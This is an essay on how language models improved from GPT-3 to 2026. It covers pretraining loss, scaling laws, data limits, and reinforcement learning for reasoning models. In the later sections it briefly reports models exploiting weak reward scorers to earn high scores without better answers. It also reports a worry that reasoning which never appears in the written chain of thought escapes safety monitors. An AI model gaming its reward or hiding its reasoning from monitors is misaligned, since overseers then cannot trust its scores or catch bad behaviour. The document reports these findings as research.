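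Getting the best scores from a base model often took a program of megabytes or even gigabytes. After the developers' own tuning, a program several orders of magnitude shorter achieved the same scores. So pretraining had already made the performance possible, and tuning made it easy to obtain. This supports Zhou and colleagues' view that most of the information comes from pretraining, but tuning does more than the word "style" suggests.

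### Where tuning fails, and where it adds something

If tuning mostly brings out abilities a model gained in pretraining, it should be less effective at adding ones the model lacks. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers pretrained a model only on error-free mathematical solutions, so it never saw anyone correct a mistake. Fine-tuning failed to teach it to correct mistakes unless the fine-tuning lasted about as long as pretraining had.

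Teaching a model new facts also takes a lot of text. In *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Yang (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter base model on 265 articles and short books, then asked it multiple-choice questions about them without showing it the texts. The texts totaled 1.3 million tokens, more than LIMA's whole training set, but after training on them the model scored below its original 39.5%. It reached 56.2% only after training on 455 million tokens of varied descriptions that GPT-4 had generated from the texts.

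More human feedback doesn't seem to keep adding ability either. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained more than 20 models and found that gains came early and then levelled off. In one typical run, reinforcement learning raised a 9-billion-parameter model's average on five tests from 50.7 to 52.3. When the preference model stayed the same size, larger language models gained less than smaller ones. Hou and colleagues thought errors in the preference model might be one cause.

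But tuning can create an ability when the model already has the component skills. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught three small language models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, turning 48213 into 82134. The other adds 3 to the first digit, wrapping round after 9, and turns 48213 into 78213. The models did each operation almost perfectly but never solved a held-out problem that combined them, even with 64 attempts per problem.

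Qu then rewarded the models for fully correct solutions. Two of the three learned nothing because they never produced one and so received no reward. The third had solved a few training problems by luck, and its score rose to 48%.

Qu gave another copy of each model 100 worked combinations before the reward training. One of the two models that had failed then solved 6% of the held-out problems before the reward training and 45% after it. The demonstrations alone did not teach the skill reliably, but they made success common enough for the reward training to reinforce it. The models are tiny and the task is artificial, so the percentages won't carry over to large models, but the mechanism probably will. It explains how a small number of labels can have a disproportionately large effect.

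### The experts who write today's problems

OpenAI generally told InstructGPT's contractors to skip prompts they lacked the expertise to judge. AI companies have since sought out experts. Firms such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor recruit doctors, lawyers, programmers and mathematicians to write difficult problems and the reference answers or marking schemes for them.

Part of this work still consists of writing answers for the model to copy. Much of it is used instead to check answers that the model produces, which is how developers train reasoning models. A problem with a checkable answer can provide more training than a demonstration, because the model can attempt it thousands of times and learn from each attempt that succeeds.

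The leading companies don't publish how many such problems they buy, so outsiders can't repeat the InstructGPT comparison for a 2026 model. The total is almost certainly still tiny beside the pretraining text. Even so, GPT-3 and GPT-4 don't show that labels no longer matter. Ng complained that every new task needed its own huge set of examples, which is no longer true. But if every new profession needs its own experts to write and mark problems, progress towards general AI will depend partly on how quickly companies can hire them, and on whether models can learn to do that work too.

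## GPT-4.5 and the limits of more text, 2024 to 2026

In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model up to then. OpenAI had already shifted its focus to reasoning models, which it trained with rewards to work through a problem before answering. GPT-4.5 had no training of that kind. It is therefore the closest thing to a test of whether predicting more text, with little else added, makes a model smarter or only more reliable, which GPT-3 had left open.

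### A bigger model against one that reasons

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) divides progress into two kinds. It says that training on raw text, which it calls "unsupervised learning", gives a model wider knowledge and better intuition, while training in reasoning lets it solve hard problems in science and logic. It presents GPT-4.5 as the next step in unsupervised learning after GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

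OpenAI did not publish how much computing power it used for GPT-4.5. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said the model was at "that next order of magnitude", according to The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 is proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm*. That suggests about ten times GPT-4's computing power, or somewhat less if he was also counting gains in efficiency.

The test doesn't isolate the effect of size, because OpenAI also changed the model's design and trained it partly on data derived from smaller models. It also used supervised fine-tuning and human feedback, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*. GPT-4o had been through similar tuning, so comparing the two models removes much of the effect of feedback, but not the effect of the new design. The table also includes o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, running at its highest effort.

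| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (advanced science questions) | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (school mathematics contest) | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
| MMMLU (general knowledge in many languages) | 85.1% | 81.5% | 81.1% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 32.6% | 23.3% | 10.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 38.0% | 30.7% | 61.0% |

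GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test OpenAI listed, and human testers preferred its answers on 57% to 63% of queries, depending on the type of query. It was strongest on knowledge. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it got 62.5% right, while the other three models in OpenAI's chart got 15% to 47%. It got another 37.1% wrong, so it almost never declined to answer.

The smaller model did much better than GPT-4.5 on mathematics. But GPT-4.5 scored about four times as high as GPT-4o, which looks like the kind of gain in reasoning that nostalgebraist had said more text would not bring. A modest improvement may be enough to produce that gain, because small gains per step add up over a long task, as janus had pointed out. If a solution needs 50 correct steps in a row, GPT-4o's score of 9.3% corresponds to a 4.6% chance of a mistake at each step, and GPT-4.5's 36.7% to a chance of about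 2%. The score alone can't show whether GPT-4.5 was smarter or only more reliable.

GPT-4.5's high price was a more awkward result for people who thought training on more text would be enough to reach general AI. OpenAI called the model "very large and compute-intensive" and wasn't sure it would keep offering it to developers.

### What ten times the computing power buys

Diminishing returns were part of the scaling law from the start. In the formula that Branwen used, loss is proportional to $C^{-0.048}$, where $C$ is computing power, so a tenfold increase multiplies the loss by

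$$10^{-0.048} \approx 0.895$$

Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 10.5%. Starting from the 1.73 that the formula gives for GPT-3, three such increases bring the loss to 1.55, then 1.39, then 1.24. Each step gains slightly less than the one before and takes ten times as much compute. Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025) reported that pretraining "has begun to offer diminishing returns", but returns were already diminishing in 2020. Diminishing returns are different from a wall, which would mean that the loss had stopped following the curve.

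Outsiders could not check this for GPT-4.5 until November 2026, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's base models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He measured them on OpenAI's own code. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* collects remarks in which staff explain that the company prefers this test because the code has never been public.

GPT-4's loss on this code was about 0.91 and GPT-4.5's was 0.876, a fall of under 4%. The pure power law predicts a fall of 10.5% for ten times the computing power, roughly three times as much. The shortfall disappears if about 0.6 of the loss is unavoidable, because the law then applies only to the remaining 0.31, and 10.5% of 0.31 is 0.03. The 0.6 is a guess from one pair of models, and Pachocki wrote that nobody knows how much of the loss is unavoidable. OpenAI also switched to a larger vocabulary of tokens between GPT-4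 and GPT-4o, and longer tokens are harder to guess, so the chart understates the improvement if it isn't corrected for the change. According to Chen, GPT-4.5 matched OpenAI's projections.

Set beside a measure of ability, the same losses give a clearer answer. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on figures from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, pairs each loss with a score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale:

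| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 (reasoning) | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored ten points higher. The reasoning model o1 scored more than 15 points higher than GPT-4o with almost no change in loss, presumably because OpenAI had built it on the same base model or a very similar one. Lowering the loss did improve general ability, as supporters of scaling had predicted, but in 2025 it was no longer the cheapest way to do so.

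### How much text there is

The other worry was that developers would run out of text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the scaling law and found that, for a fixed amount of computing power, training on about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss, compared with the 1.7 used for GPT-3. Their model Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, outperformed Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model four times its size trained with about the same computing power.

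The rule makes it possible to work out how much text a given budget calls for. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so with $D = 20N$ tokens for $N$ parameters,

$$C = 6ND = 120N^2, \qquad N = \sqrt{C/120}$$

| Operations | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| $3.15\times10^{23}$ (GPT-3's budget) | 51 billion | 1 trillion |
| $10^{26}$ | 910 billion | 18 trillion |
| $10^{28}$ | 9.1 trillion | 180 trillion |

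By this rule, GPT-3 was more than three times too large for the computing power used to train it, and it had less than a third of the text it needed. The rule also implies that the amount of text needed grows only with the square root of computing power, so a training run with a hundred times the computing power needs ten times the text.

In 2024 the research institute Epoch AI estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to be using all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032. Under the Chinchilla rule, that much text would be enough for a training run of about $2.7\times10^{28}$ operations. The text could run short much sooner, though, because developers often train small models on far more text than the rule suggests, to make them cheaper to use. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900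 per parameter.

How much a shortage would hurt depends on the form of the law. In the version with a floor described earlier, the terms for model size and data add up, so a larger model still helps a little when the text stays the same. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, derives a harsher version from theory:

$$L(N,D) \approx \max\left(\frac{A}{N^{a}},\ \frac{B}{D^{b}}\right) + H$$

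$H$ is the floor. Whichever term is larger sets the rest, so once text is the scarcer resource, adding parameters gains almost nothing.

Models can also write training text, as they did for GPT-4.5, though both versions treat $D$ as something a developer either has or lacks. In Yang's experiment with 265 articles and books, training on the originals failed, but training on GPT-4's varied descriptions of them worked. Developers can use this method to get more out of existing text, but it's less clear that it can supply facts or ideas that nobody has written down.

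### The predictions of a wall

Marcus predicted a wall as early as March 2022, in an article for the magazine Nautilus titled "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". According to R&D World, he later told an audience at the Royal Society that he had argued in the article that scaling "was not a law of the universe" and would not solve the core problems. GPT-4 came out a year after the article, and on Pachocki's chart the loss falls from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, the largest drop between major models until 2026. There was no wall in 2022, at least not in the loss. But Marcus was right that the scaling law is an observed regularity, like Moore's law for computer chips, and that such regularities can end.

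The idea came up again in November 2024, when The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that the newest large models were improving less than their developers had hoped. One of them was Orion, which OpenAI released three months later as GPT-4.5.

Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to found his own company, gave the argument its best-known form in a talk at NeurIPS that December. He argued that computing power keeps growing but data does not, because there is only one internet, so pretraining in its familiar form would end. He suggested that developers would turn to agents, text written by models and more computation when models answer questions, and he did not conclude that AI would stop improving.

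In 2025 Sutskever described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes him as saying that it was now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". His view matters because he had done as much as anyone to start the age of scaling.

Despite these warnings, AI was not slowing down. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an acceleration to April 2024, after which the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast as over the previous two years. Epoch AI linked the change to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

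They were, however, largely accurate about pretraining. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reads OpenAI's chart as showing little difference between the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. Marcus told the Royal Society in October 2025 that GPT-5 was "just okay" and that the scaling trend had begun to fade. He had a point about OpenAI's pretraining, but not about what the finished models could do.

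### Pretraining picks up again

The events of 2026 suggest that one company's losses flattened for a time because the company had trouble carrying out the method, rather than because the method had reached its limit.

In the spring OpenAI finished a new pretraining run, code-named Spud. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said it was the result of "maybe two years' worth of research", but didn't say how large it was. He said better pretraining makes every later stage easier, because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes as it tries out ideas. Qu's small models depended on pretraining in the same way, because reward could only reinforce solutions that a model already produced now and then.

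OpenAI's losses then dropped quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a study for the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the chart. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, reached 0.761, and an unreleased model reached 0.732. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka took the chart as proof of his title, but the line before 2026 is too flat to give the word "still" much support.

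Computing power alone probably can't account for a drop of that size. Under the pure power law, getting from GPT-4.5's loss to Astra's would take about 19 times the computing power, which is conceivable. But the pure law overestimated what GPT-4.5 gained from its tenfold increase. With the floor of 0.6 needed to fit GPT-4.5's result, the same drop would take about 75,000 times the computing power, which nobody has. Either OpenAI made unusually poor use of GPT-4.5's budget, or its methods had improved a great deal since. Pachocki attributed the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and to a lesser extent to AI systems doing some of the work.

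gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, argues for a simple version of this: OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem with Spud, and then applied its accumulated research and spare computing power all at once. Anthropic's losses fit that story well. They are in different units, so only the shapes of the two curves can be compared, as Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, points out. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and then to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November 2026. That is about 0.0015 a month in the first period and 0.0026 in the second, faster but nothing like seven times faster. If the internet's text had run out for everyone in 2024, Anthropic's curve should have flattened too. It did pause, at 0.279 for three versions of Sonnet in a row,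 but those were mid-sized models and may have shared a base.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's chart comes from the measurement, and OpenAI concedes that it tested on a small amount of text, as thezvi reports. Measuring loss on code could also mislead, because if OpenAI has been training its recent models on a larger share of code, their loss on code would fall faster than their loss on everything else.

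### What "scaling" now refers to

On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, answered Pachocki with figures from Anthropic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. Kaplan was also one of the first people to measure the returns to size, in his work on the 2020 scaling law.

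The limit of $10^{26}$ operations is about 320 times GPT-3's training budget. By the 2020 formula, that increase lowers the loss by 24%. Getting from GPT-3 to models that do professional work for hours at a time was expected to take far more computing power. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model trained within the limit would need at most 18 trillion tokens, about 6% of Epoch AI's estimate of the stock of text. So on Anthropic's evidence, neither money nor text was the tightest constraint on its released models.

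Researchers often describe better methods as a gain in "effective" computing power. If a new method reaches the same loss with a tenth of the operations, it counts as a tenfold increase in computing power. This lets people call almost any improvement scaling. The word now covers three different things: making a single training run bigger, spending more on computing in total, and getting more out of each operation. Kaplan's figures are evidence against the importance of bigger training runs, but not against the importance of total spending, since he still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Laboratories use it to generate data, to do reinforcement learning and to run the experiments through which they find better methods.

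For some abilities, the size of the pretraining run still seems to matter a lot. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared thousands of openly available models to find the score that the best tuned models reach for a given amount of pretraining. That score hardly changed over time on four of six tests, including tests of science and professional knowledge, but it kept rising on hard mathematics. Base models already came close to the best tuned models on knowledge but fell well short of them on mathematics. GPT-4.5 has the same profile, ahead on facts but far behind o3-mini on contest problems. These results don't contradict Kaplan, because the main comparison covers periods ending in March 2025 that are too short for steady improvements in pretraining methods to show up clearly.

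None of this vindicates the critics who wanted a different kind of system. Companies keep their new methods secret, so outsiders can't tell how far they have moved from the way GPT-3 was built, but the loss that Pachocki and Kaplan published still measures how badly a model predicts text. Sutskever's forecast has held up better. The gains came from research done on big computers, as he predicted, though much of that research went into the pretraining he had expected to end.

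This makes general AI harder to forecast. Branwen's rough date of 2038 rested on a fixed method and the falling price of computation, both of which anyone can look up. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier indefinitely without using more than $10^{26}$ operations in a single run. If so, forecasters could learn very little from the size of the largest run about how close general AI is. They would have to predict how quickly a few companies make discoveries, some of which are starting to come from the companies' own models.

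## Reasoning models from 2024: learning from checked answers

OpenAI's base models improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so thezvi credits almost all of the company's progress in that period to later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. These models write out their working, or chain of thought, before they answer. Developers train them mainly by reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks whose answers can be checked by a program or against an answer key.

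Writing out intermediate steps helps because a language model normally does a fixed amount of calculation for each token. The tokens it writes become part of its input, so a model that writes 5,000 tokens of working can carry a calculation much further than one that has to answer immediately.

OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74.4% of the problems in that year's AIME mathematics contest, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o. Accuracy rose steadily as OpenAI multiplied the computing power it used for reinforcement learning, and it also rose when the model worked longer on each problem.

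OpenAI gave few details of the training. *o1 a technical primer* describes a model that learned to search for solutions inside its own chain of thought, with no separate search program. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observers thought OpenAI had also used step-by-step reasoning written by people. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that reasoning models don't have to depend on human labels in this way. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that worked without any human-written solutions.

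### How one right answer changes a model

Suppose the problem is to add up the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by neither 2 nor 3. All the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050. The multiples of 2 add up to 2,550 and the multiples of 3 to 1,683, and subtracting both leaves 817. That is wrong, because it subtracts the multiples of 6 twice. Adding back their sum, 816, gives the right answer, 1,633.

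The model writes eight attempts, which differ because each token is chosen partly at random. Six give the answer 817. In the other two, the model tests its method on the numbers 1 to 6, gets 0 where the answer is plainly 1 + 5 = 6, finds the mistake and finishes with 1,633. A checker ignores the working and compares only the final number with the answer key, giving 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

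DeepSeek's training rule then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of attempt $i$, $G$ is the number of attempts, and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. With two right answers out of eight, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right attempt gets $(1-0.25)/0.433 = +1.73$ and each wrong one gets $(0-0.25)/0.433 = -0.58$.

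Training makes every token in the right attempts more likely and every token in the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to these numbers. The model therefore becomes more likely to test a method on a small case, even though nobody labeled that step as good. Pointless habits in the right attempts become more likely too, but they appear about as often in wrong attempts, so over many problems the effects roughly cancel.

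When all the attempts are right, or all are wrong, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing. A rare success has a large effect. In DeepSeek's groups of 16, a single right attempt gets +3.87 and each wrong one gets −0.26. DeepSeek also limited how far one update could change the probabilities, and penalised drift from a recent version of the model, much as OpenAI had done with InstructGPT.

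For programming problems, the checker runs the code against a set of tests. DeepSeek didn't score reasoning with the kind of preference model used in RLHF, because it had found that a model learns to exploit the scorer's mistakes during long training.

### Five million attempts

DeepSeek applied this method directly to a base model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and called the result R1-Zero. Training took 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human contestants. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised the score to 86.7%.

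R1-Zero's attempts grew steadily longer as it used more tokens to check its work and try other approaches, although no reward depended on length. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent.

Some of the gain may have simpler causes. Base models often answer in the wrong format, so part of the early improvement could have come from learning the right one. Guo and colleagues also doubled the maximum length of an attempt after step 8,200, and the score jumped at that point.

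People still contributed a great deal. DeepSeek's training set for reasoning contained more than 80,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic, each with an answer or a set of tests. DeepSeek had also trained the base model on a large amount of mathematics and code from the web, along with some pages of answers generated by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says this earlier training let the base model produce plausible attempts, some of which could then be rewarded.

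R1-Zero learned without being shown how to solve the problems. An answer key takes much less work to write than a set of worked solutions, because each answer can be a single number.

By LeCun's measure, this reward was only the cherry on the cake, because a verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit, and 5.3 million verdicts carry less than 700 kilobytes. Surprisingly, that was enough to raise a contest score by 62 points. The obvious explanation is that the base model could already solve the problems but rarely did.

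### What a model can do in many attempts

One way to test that explanation is to give the base model more tries. Researchers use a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem in 5% of its attempts has a probability of $1-0.95^{64}$, or about 96%, of solving it at least once in 64 independent attempts.

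Extra attempts are useful if something can pick out the right one. OpenAI trained a version of o1 for programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. It scored 213 points with the 50 submissions per problem that the rules allowed, and 362 points, enough for a gold medal, when allowed 10,000.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to compare models before and after RL on checkable tasks. The models they tested on mathematics had 7 to 32 billion parameters. The RL-trained models solved more problems on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

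Reward training can improve a model's score on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it solves over many attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems in 5% of its attempts, and training raises that rate to 90% on 60 of the problems but lowers it to zero on the other 40. The average score on one attempt rises from 5% to 54%, but the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts falls from 96% to 60%.

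Yue and colleagues saw this trade-off in their own training run, where the score on one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while the score over 256 attempts fell. A likely reason is that rare solutions seldom come up during training. If the model solves a problem once in 200 attempts, a group of eight attempts contains a success only about 4% of the time. Learning from easier problems may also make the rare solution even less likely.

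### How far the finding goes

Lucky guesses are a serious problem for this method. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random has a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that right answers often come with faulty reasoning, and more often on harder problems.

Yue and colleagues therefore checked the working by hand for the hardest problems the models had solved. On the school mathematics test GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems. On the AIME, it had one for 5 of the 6 they could judge. They found the same crossover in programming, where a guess almost never passes all the tests. So the base models really could solve many of the problems, though the AIME sample is too small to show exactly how many.

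The same paper also makes the stronger claim that all the reasoning of the trained models was already present in the base models. There is less evidence for this. Part of it is a test, on two AIME problems, of how much probability the base model assigned to the trained model's answers.

The results also come from fairly small models and short training runs. Yue and colleagues thought that longer training, or tasks in which a model acts and gets responses over many turns, might change the results. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters kept a clear lead over their base versions after reward training. But its tests stopped at 16 attempts, and many of the crossovers that Yue and colleagues found appeared only with more attempts than that.

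Yue and colleagues found that distillation, which means fine-tuning a model on solutions written by a stronger one, raised the score at every number of attempts they tried. In their comparison, distillation extended what the model could do, while training with rewards made it more consistent.

Making a model more consistent can still matter a great deal on long tasks because small gains on each step multiply, as janus argued in the debate over GPT-3. Pass@k on short contest problems tends not to measure this kind of gain.

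### At the edge of what a model can do

Nobody knows exactly what is in a large model's pretraining text, so it is hard to tell whether a skill is new. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by generating all the text themselves. They trained models of 100 million parameters on arithmetic word problems that took between 2 and 10 operations, then trained them further with reinforcement learning on problems of various lengths. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, which rules out lucky guesses.

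On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reward improved the score on one attempt but never the score over 128 attempts, which matches what Yue and colleagues found. The base models could occasionally solve problems with 11 to 14 operations, and training on these with reward raised the 128-attempt score both on them and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base models almost never solved. Training on the longest problems didn't work nearly as well, because the models had too few successes to learn from.

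Zhang, Neubig and Yue argue that this reconciles the conflicting studies. Mathematics and programming tests mostly test what models already learned in pretraining, so rewarding correct answers adds little. Models gain new ability when the problems are hard for them but not out of reach.

They also tested whether a skill would carry over to a new setting. The models learned to solve long problems in one setting, such as animals in a zoo, but saw only the simplest problems in another, such as teachers in a school. The models were then rewarded on problems from both settings. When the second setting made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, reward did not extend the skill to it. At 1%, which is still 100 million of the 10 billion tokens, the models learned to solve even the longest problems there.

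Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, ran a larger experiment on chess. Their models first learned to predict moves in human games, then to write out possible lines of play before choosing a move. Finally, the models were trained on puzzles, with a reward of 1 if every move in the solution was correct and 0 otherwise.

On easy puzzles, reward mostly strengthened good moves the models already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three. It also strengthened wrong moves, which helps explain why the score over 16 attempts barely changed for the larger models while the score on one attempt kept rising.

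Shen and colleagues take this as evidence that reward does more than sharpen existing abilities. But much of their disagreement with Yue and colleagues is about what counts as new. A model that plays a move 4% of the time will almost certainly play it within 100 attempts, so under pass@k that move counts as one the base model can already make. If a puzzle needs three such moves in a row, the base model finds all three about six times in 100,000 attempts, which is so rare that it makes little difference whether the ability is called new.

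### Pretraining sets the level

The chess experiment also measured how much the reward stage depended on the stage before it. Shen and colleagues trained 36 combinations of pretraining and reward. A model's loss at predicting human games was an excellent guide to its puzzle score after reward training, and a better guide the more reward training it had. The rank correlation rose from 0.93 to 0.99. Models that had seen more games also improved faster once the reward started. The researchers summarised this in a formula:

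$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}})$$

$R$ is the score on one attempt, $C$ is the computing power spent on reward training, and $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference amount of computing power. $L$ is the pretraining loss, $N$ the number of parameters and $T$ the number of pretraining tokens. A lower loss raises the first term, so the model starts from a higher score. The second term means that each tenfold increase in reward training adds about the same number of points for a given model, and more points for a model with more pretraining. The formula holds only until the score nears its ceiling.

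Chess is very different from ordinary language. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated part of the study with a 1-billion-parameter language model and mathematics problems, but they did this with only one size of model.

OpenAI reached a related result with its own models in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), which measured how well models reason when they have to answer without writing anything down. This ability improved as the base model got better at predicting text, and with some changes to the model's design. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected further evidence that models that predict text better also tend to reason better without writing.

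This matters for the argument about text prediction because it separates two abilities that a contest score combines: how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down, and how well it uses written reasoning. Better pretraining lets a model take a bigger step each time it writes something, and reward teaches it which steps to take and when to go back. Wang and colleagues were mainly worried about safety, because developers read the chain of thought to catch bad behaviour and can't read reasoning that a model never writes.

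### Subjects without an answer key

Most work does not come with an answer key, so the value of this training depends on how far it carries over. DeepSeek's later model, R1, gives some idea. The company started again from the base model, fine-tuned it on a few thousand readable examples of reasoning, and then rewarded it mainly on checkable problems. After that it added more fine-tuning, with writing and other general tasks, and a last round of reward that included preference models. It tested the model after each stage:

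| Test | Before reward on checkable problems | After it | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces rating (competitive programming) | 1,534 | 1,687 | 2,029 |
| MMLU-Pro (hard questions in many subjects) | 74.1% | 83.8% | 84.0% |
| IF-Eval (following exact instructions) | 71.7% | 72.0% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) | 50.1% | 55.8% | 87.6% |
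| ArenaHard (difficult open-ended requests) | 77.0% | 73.2% | 92.3% |

Rewarding DeepSeek's model for correct answers to checkable problems also helped it with other questions that have a right answer. It did little for following instructions, and its effect on open-ended requests was mixed. Scores on both rose most in the later stages, when DeepSeek trained for them more directly. The open-ended scores may overstate the improvement, because another model judges those tests, and DeepSeek had used the prompt format of one of them, ArenaHard, to produce the data for its own preference model.

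The results for o1 look similar. On a test of advanced science questions, it beat GPT-4o by 33 points in physics, about 25 in chemistry and 8 in biology. Physics problems usually involve the most calculation, which may be why scores rose most there. When OpenAI asked people to compare answers, they strongly preferred o1-preview, an early version, for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some writing and language tasks.

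*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes two studies of whether gains from training with rewards in one field carry over to others. Huan and colleagues found that gains from such training on mathematics carried over better than gains from supervised fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues found that the benefit was uneven and that rarer tasks needed their own training data. So there is some transfer, but not enough for a developer to expect that training a model on contest problems will make it good at legal work.

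The alternative is to find a way to score the other tasks, but models exploit weak scorers. DeepSeek used preference rewards in only the last 400 steps of R1's training, because with more steps the model began to earn high scores without giving better answers. R1-Zero had trained against checkers for 10,400 steps without this problem. DeepSeek also left mathematical proofs out of its training because it had no reliable way to mark them. Proofs have since become usable, because a computer can check a proof written in a formal language, but no such language exists for essays or business plans.

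### What came from prediction and what came from reward

OpenAI researchers had proposed adding reinforcement learning to models like GPT-3, and reasoning models showed they were right. The models got their knowledge and nearly all the individual reasoning steps from learning to predict text. Reinforcement learning then trained them to choose the right steps often enough to finish long problems. On problems near the limit of their ability, it also let them build solutions they had almost never produced before.

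This also means that a developer can't replace one kind of training with the other. In the chess experiment, it was best to put almost all of a small budget into pretraining, because training with reward achieved little with a weak model. As the budget grew, the best share for reward rose from 5% to 32% for a 20-million-parameter model. Those percentages can't be assumed to hold for a large language model, but the general pattern fits OpenAI's move to training with reward once it had a strong base model.

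How soon general AI arrives depends a great deal on how many attempts each kind of work allows. R1-Zero needed about 5.3 million attempts, which is practical when a program can check each one in seconds or minutes. But it takes years to find out whether a new drug or school curriculum works. Models will have to learn such work from human records, from simulations or by transferring skills from other tasks, and the evidence from reasoning models is that skills transfer only in part.

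## The ARC puzzles: a test designed to resist scale

Reasoning models do best on tasks they can practise. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the deep-learning library Keras, has argued since 2019 that a score gained through practice is weak evidence of intelligence. He designed the ARC puzzles to make practice nearly useless, and for years language models scored close to zero on them while their scores on other tests rose sharply. By November 2026 the best models had passed 95% on all three versions, though they needed supporting software on the third. Whether these results count for or against scaling depends on what produced the gains.

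### Intelligence as efficiency

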